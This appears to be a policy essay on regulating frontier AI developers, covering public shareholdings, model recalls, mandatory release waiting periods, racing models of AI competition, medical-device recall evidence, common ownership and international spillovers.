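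Scenarica argues that AI differs from earlier cases because a regulator and a shareholder both want banks, carmakers and oil fields to be healthy. But their interests can conflict in those industries too. NHTSA's recalls cost GM money while the Treasury held shares in it, and an order to shut down an unsafe oil platform would cost the Norwegian state money. AI may still be a harder case, because officials might have to act on test results before a model had hurt anybody. They would then be accepting a definite loss on the shares to prevent harm that might never have happened.

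### Ways to reduce the conflict

Holding equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce a government's loss from a recall of one company's model. If OpenAI lost $85.2 billion and its competitors gained half of that, a fund with 5 per cent of each company would lose $2.1 billion, compared with $4.3 billion if it held only OpenAI. But the government would lose more from rules that affect the whole industry. A strict approval law that took 10 per cent off the $800 billion of holdings in The Fulcrum's estimate would cost the fund $80 billion.

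Non-voting shares would not change these sums. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026) remarks that a large holder without votes "still has the regulator's phone".

A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel pays no income, so a recall costs the government nothing as a shareholder. However, it concentrates power in whoever may use its veto, which at U.S. Steel is the president. A golden share in an AI developer would be safer if the law limited the veto to specific dangers and required the government to publish its reasons for using it.

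Norway's experience suggests that putting the shares in an independent fund is worthwhile, but that the separation between ownership and regulation has to be maintained, since governments can move agencies between ministries at will. Congress could give the head of the safety agency a fixed term and forbid the fund's managers from discussing pending decisions with the agency, but the president would still have an interest in both the fund and the agency.

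The fund could go further by diversifying away from AI companies. Norway's oil wealth fund invests only abroad, so it holds no shares in Equinor, the Norwegian oil company. An American fund could take money from AI companies through a tax, or sell donated shares gradually, and invest the proceeds across the world economy. A recall would then barely affect the fund's value. But if AI companies did far better than other companies, the public would miss some of the gains that many supporters of public ownership want it to share.

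Courts offer less protection against a lenient regulator than against a strict one. A developer can challenge a recall order, but when officials decide not to recall a model, outsiders may never learn there was a decision to challenge. A government that holds shares in a developer could reduce this problem by having its testers report serious findings to Congress and the agency at the same time. It could also require the agency to explain in writing, within a few days, why it left the model on sale.

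## How competition between developers changes each power

A government that recalls one developer's model, or spares a developer it partly owns, also affects that developer's competitors. The worked example has so far included only one developer. When competitors are added, a developer that tests for another week may lose customers to one that doesn't. Customers can also switch to another developer's model when officials withdraw the one they use.

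### The racing argument

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. If e is 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

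Close rivals make the leader less careful. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. Boeing's rush to answer Airbus with the 737 MAX looks somewhat similar. Extra teams usually increase the risk, partly because they make a close rival more likely.

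The surprising result concerns information. The table applies the paper's formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, with e = 1.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to improve its chances, and a leader that knows its rival is close does the same. But making capabilities public sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent if every team's capability is public and 56 per cent if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because the strongest of many teams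 is unlikely to be weak.

If the model is right, a government that publishes test scores could speed up a race by showing developers how close they are to each other. But teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to what the others do.

### Later models and an experiment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change their development speed at any time. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading model gets further ahead of safety research. The companies can hold back without government intervention if the danger is high enough. They race if it is low, and either outcome is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their internal models until launch, because a company that secretly speeds up can then build a larger lead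 before its rival responds.

So ignorance is safer in one model and transparency in the other. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are more realistic for frontier developers, which release AI systems every few months and can respond to each other. A government tester could also combine parts of both approaches by confirming to each company that its rivals are keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing their scores.

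*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

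Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first to market can tempt firms to release too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. A recall power could give cautious developers more reason to wait, because they could learn from a competitor's release what officials will tolerate.

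*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between companies in an illustrative scenario where AI increasingly automates AI research. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk is 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per cent with four. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent, but it would leave only 0.06 per cent of computing power for research on capabilities, which is close to a ban. The best rule that delayed the end of the period by no more than a year would still leave a 47 per cent risk. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparisons are more useful than the absolute levels. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common rule cuts the risk to about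 4 per cent.

Experiments on AI races are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

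The researchers had predicted that players facing a maximum setback risk of 90 per cent would behave more safely than those facing 60 per cent, but found no difference. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, although this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A short game is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave, but the setback somewhat resembles a recall, and making it more likely did not noticeably change how people raced.

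### The worked example with competitors

Suppose competition raises the developer's cost of delay from $50 million to $120 million a week, because each week of delay now also loses it $70 million of business to rivals. The threat of a $6 billion recall makes the first week of extra testing worth about $100 million to the developer. That was enough to justify the week when delay cost $50 million, but it is less than $120 million, so the developer goes back to doing no extra testing.

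Competition probably makes a recall more expensive too, because customers have alternatives. The developer would test only if a recall cost more than $7.6 billion, and would test for the original 2.8 weeks if it cost about $17.2 billion. If the cost of a recall rose in the same proportion as the cost of delay, to $14.4 billion, the developer would test for about 2.1 weeks. Competition therefore weakens a recall threat when customers switch quickly to a newer model but soon return after a recall, as many of Anthropic's customers seem to have done.

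Society's ideal testing period stays at 9.2 weeks, because the additional $70 million a week goes to competitors. This widens the gap between the developer's ideal testing period and society's.

If every developer has to wait 30 days before releasing each new model, none gains on the others during the wait, so the cost of delay falls back to $50 million a week. In the table, the $6 billion recall threat is also in place.

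| Effect of a 30-day wait on one developer | It waits alone | Everyone waits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $514 million | $214 million |
| Fall in its expected loss from a flaw | $263 million | $263 million |
| Net effect | Loses $251 million | Gains $49 million |

Each developer would therefore support the rule but would not wait unless its rivals did too. A voluntary agreement would be fragile, because a company that broke it while its rivals waited would gain about $250 million, assuming a week's lead is worth as much as a week's lag costs. Without the threat of a recall, the wait would save each developer only $66 million, and all of them would oppose the rule.

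Competing developers, like a single developer, have no reason to test beyond day 30, so legislators who set that period probably determine how long the whole industry tests.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In an open letter on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers similarly argued that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By early August, 1,324 people had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

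The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to coordinate their pace themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

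Developers that agree among themselves to wait before releasing a model could be taking a legal risk, because competition law forbids rivals to agree on limiting output. Felstead (2026) writes that frontier developers want to work together on safety but fear liability. A wait required by law largely avoids this problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

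In Gan's scenario, if only one of three companies adopts the strict common limit, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about credible commitments by a single firm, which in their model lead rivals to slow down too. The two results are compatible, and there is still a reason for a common rule under both.

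However, a 30-day check at release is a much weaker rule than the one Gan studies, because it delays sales but leaves companies free to race inside their own data centres. Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness. When Gan raises every company's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, capability research also rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

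### Rivals outside the rule

A shared wait helps less if some competitors don't have to wait. Suppose half of the business a waiting developer could lose would go to foreign companies or open-weight models that the law doesn't cover. The wait then costs $85 million a week, or $364 million in total, and each developer loses about $100 million from it. Developers stop favouring the rule once about a sixth of that business would go to outsiders. The rule can still be worth having, since it prevents about $1.3 billion of expected harm per release, but the companies would lobby against it.

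Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, since open-weight models there are catching up. The strength of this objection depends on what the rule delays. A 30-day check at release delays each launch, but the delays don't add up, because the developer can keep training the next model. A foreign competitor that was six months behind in the market would then be five months behind. Amodei proposes a wait before companies may use a new model to build its successor, and those delays would add up. At 60 days for each of four generations, they would total about eight months, which is longer than the six-month lead.

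Open-weight models put a different kind of pressure on the rule, because customers can keep using them whatever happens to their developer. They may also depend on the hosted models they compete with. Willison reports that Anthropic's statement on open weights called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's better model. Delaying a hosted model's release also delays any competitors that train on its answers. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the crackdown, and the argument doesn't apply to developers that make their own advances.

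### Rivals' response to a recall

The best evidence on how competitors respond to recalls comes from medical devices. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) used FDA records from 2003 to 2015 to measure how long companies took to submit their next new product. For modest improvements on existing devices, the average gap was 160 days. When a company's own recalls over the previous two years were one standard deviation higher (a fairly large but not unusual increase), its next submission took 75 days longer. When its competitors' recalls were one standard deviation higher, the gap was 42 days shorter.

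Guidant, for example, recalled several of its implantable heart defibrillators in 2005 after patients died. It did not submit a new model for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession.

These estimates are uncertain. For major innovations, the overall effects were not statistically significant, perhaps because the sample had only 191 submissions. A later summary of the research, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, gives a delay of up to 43 days for a single recall of a company's own product. The 2019 version gave 197 days for a recall of the same product. All the recalls were voluntary, so the study doesn't show how rivals respond when a government orders one.

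Even so, the pattern probably applies to frontier AI. Competitors responded mainly when they had broad product ranges, and most strongly in markets with few firms. The leading AI developers have broad product ranges and compete in a market with few firms. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the June recall sent paying customers elsewhere, and that Anthropic limited paying customers to half their normal weekly use for the first week after Fable 5 returned.

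The effect on safety depends on whether rivals test less when they speed up, which Ball and colleagues did not measure. Device makers still had to satisfy the FDA before selling anything, but an American AI developer hurrying to win a recalled model's customers faces no compulsory pre-release check. Recalls are therefore safer when combined with one.

Rivals also gain a reason to look for flaws in each other's models. If a recall costs a developer $6 billion in business and half of that goes to competitors, one of them could justify spending up to $30 million on a search with a 1 per cent chance of causing the recall. This makes it harder for a developer to hide a jailbreak. Amazon's June report is an imperfect example because Amazon is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest investors.

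The same motive encourages companies to exaggerate. Officials could discourage this by testing for each reported flaw in every comparable model, including the reporting company's. A company would then have little to gain from reporting a flaw that its own model shares.

### Warnings that help competitors

Competition also makes developers less willing to report dangers in their own models. A company that warns about a dangerous capability reveals that it has built a model with that capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how a competitor that sees such a warning may speed up. Developers with a valuable lead lose the most when that happens, so they keep quiet more often than those with less to protect.

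Anthropic's announcement in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws alerted defenders, but also showed competitors what was possible. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. But OpenAI has said it started a mathematics project within days of hearing rumours of another group's breakthrough, so news of progress can quickly redirect a developer's research.

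Rewards for reporting can backfire in this model. A subsidy produces more warnings, but it also makes each warning more likely to prompt a rival to speed up. If developers report only to prevent an accident that would also hurt them, their warnings reduce the overall risk even when a rival speeds up. With a large subsidy, warnings may no longer reduce it. A confidential channel makes a rival less likely to respond to each public warning. For AI, this favours sending reports to government testers first and publishing the details once competitors can learn little from them.

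### Approval and new entrants

An approval process costs small companies more in proportion to their size. Suppose preparing for a check costs $10 million in staff and secure equipment. Anthropic earns that in under an hour and a half, but it is a fifth of the annual revenue of a start-up with sales of $50 million. The start-up may also have no older model to sell while it waits for approval. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, but not those trying to reach the frontier.

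Evidence from medical devices suggests that this burden keeps companies out of the market. Ball and colleagues cite estimates that bringing a device to market costs $31 million to $94 million. Rogers found that many more firms entered once the FDA relaxed its strictest rules. But those rules required clinical evidence, which is far more expensive than a 30-day test, so the effect on AI would probably be smaller.

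Under the racing models, having fewer entrants might be safer. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that consolidation sometimes improves safety. They also find that giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few of them, which is a reason not to simply restrict everyone's computing power. But neither their model nor Gan's includes everything that customers lose when an industry becomes concentrated. Concentration would also weaken the recall power. If only two companies sold frontier models, withdrawing one company's models would leave much of the economy dependent on the other, so officials would hesitate to order a recall.

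Approval also lets officials influence who launches first. In the worked example, a developer whose review finished two weeks after its rival's would lose $140 million in business, which gives developers a strong reason to lobby reviewers. They have less to lobby about when everyone faces the same fixed waiting period than when approval is open-ended.

### Shares in one developer or in all of them

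If the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and nothing else, it would profit from recalling a competitor's model. Suppose a recall cost Anthropic $6 billion and sent $3 billion of business to OpenAI. The government's stake would gain $150 million, but it would lose $300 million if OpenAI had to recall a model for the same flaw at the same cost. The government would have similar reasons to favour OpenAI in defence contracts and in permits for data centres. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* adds that a company with a government director could use the connection to argue for rules that keep new competitors out.

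Equal stakes in every developer would remove most of this favouritism but might weaken competition. An investor that owns part of every company in an industry gains little when one takes customers from another. Economists call this kind of shareholding common ownership, and their best-known evidence that it weakens competition comes from US airlines, which have many of the same large investment funds as shareholders.

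*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) compared changes in shareholdings with changes in airline fares on each route, and estimated that common ownership had raised fares by about 3 to 7 per cent. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) disputed this. The measure of common ownership combines shareholdings with the airlines' market shares, and the 2022 paper found that the link with fares came from the market shares. The results also depended on how researchers treated shareholders' control while airlines were bankrupt. The dispute remains open, and neither side has shown that a fund told an airline to raise its fares.

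Senator Sanders' bill would create a much more direct channel, because a single fund would appoint directors to the boards of competing companies. The American Action Forum, a think tank, compares this to one person serving on the boards of two competitors (an interlocking directorate), which American competition law generally forbids. The bill bars the fund from coordinating how the companies compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce that ban.

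Less intense competition could improve safety even if it raised prices. Suppose managers discounted business lost to rivals by the fund's share of the industry. A 5 per cent fund would reduce the cost of delay only from $120 million to $116.5 million a week, too little to change their decision. A 50 per cent fund would reduce it to $85 million, and the $6 billion recall threat would again lead managers to do some testing, though for less than five days.

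Sharing profits might make the race safer even without shared directors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In the extended model, rivals lose less if such a company wins, and firms become more willing to make the promise as the race gets more dangerous. OpenAI's proposal for a public fund may therefore have some safety value even if the fund never votes.

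A government could also own a developer outright. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a public project can make private competitors more cautious if it puts safety before speed. The project would also have to be good enough for those competitors to take seriously, which would require a lot of money.

### Competition between countries

The June order made no exception for allies, even those that share intelligence with the United States, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). The article also reported that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) described foreign leaders as worried that American rules could arbitrarily cut off their projects. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top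 AI models* (Euronews, 2026) used the phrase "wake-up call".

A week before the order, a presidential memorandum said that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American national security staff depend on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic cut off US allies in the same way. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the order "baffling" because the administration had been loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China.

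Each such recall gives foreign governments a reason to buy elsewhere or to run open-weight models on their own machines, where American officials cannot switch them off. If they did, American officials would have less control over the models used abroad. Competition between countries may also shorten recalls. The Next Web notes that several outlets linked the June reversal partly to fears that foreign rivals would gain while Fable 5 was unavailable, although officials did not give this as the reason.

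Developers can respond to strict rules by choosing where to launch. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Both decisions had more to do with personal data than with catastrophic risk, but companies could also delay or withhold a launch in response to a safety check.

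If an American check covered only sales in the United States, a developer that earned 40 per cent of its revenue abroad could launch there first and cut the cost of a 30-day wait from $214 million to about $129 million. Such a check would do little to protect Americans, because a criminal abroad could use the model to attack an American hospital. The check should therefore apply before a model's first release anywhere. The government could enforce this on foreign developers by making compliance a condition of selling in the United States, which would work best on companies that need American customers.

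If several governments demand checks, they should run them at the same time. Three 30-day checks in a row would take almost 13 weeks, compared with the ideal 9.2 weeks in the worked example, and would give developers more reason to launch in countries that don't require a check. Allies that helped to test a model would also learn about its flaws before it went on sale, and would have less reason to fear that the US government might withdraw it without telling them why.
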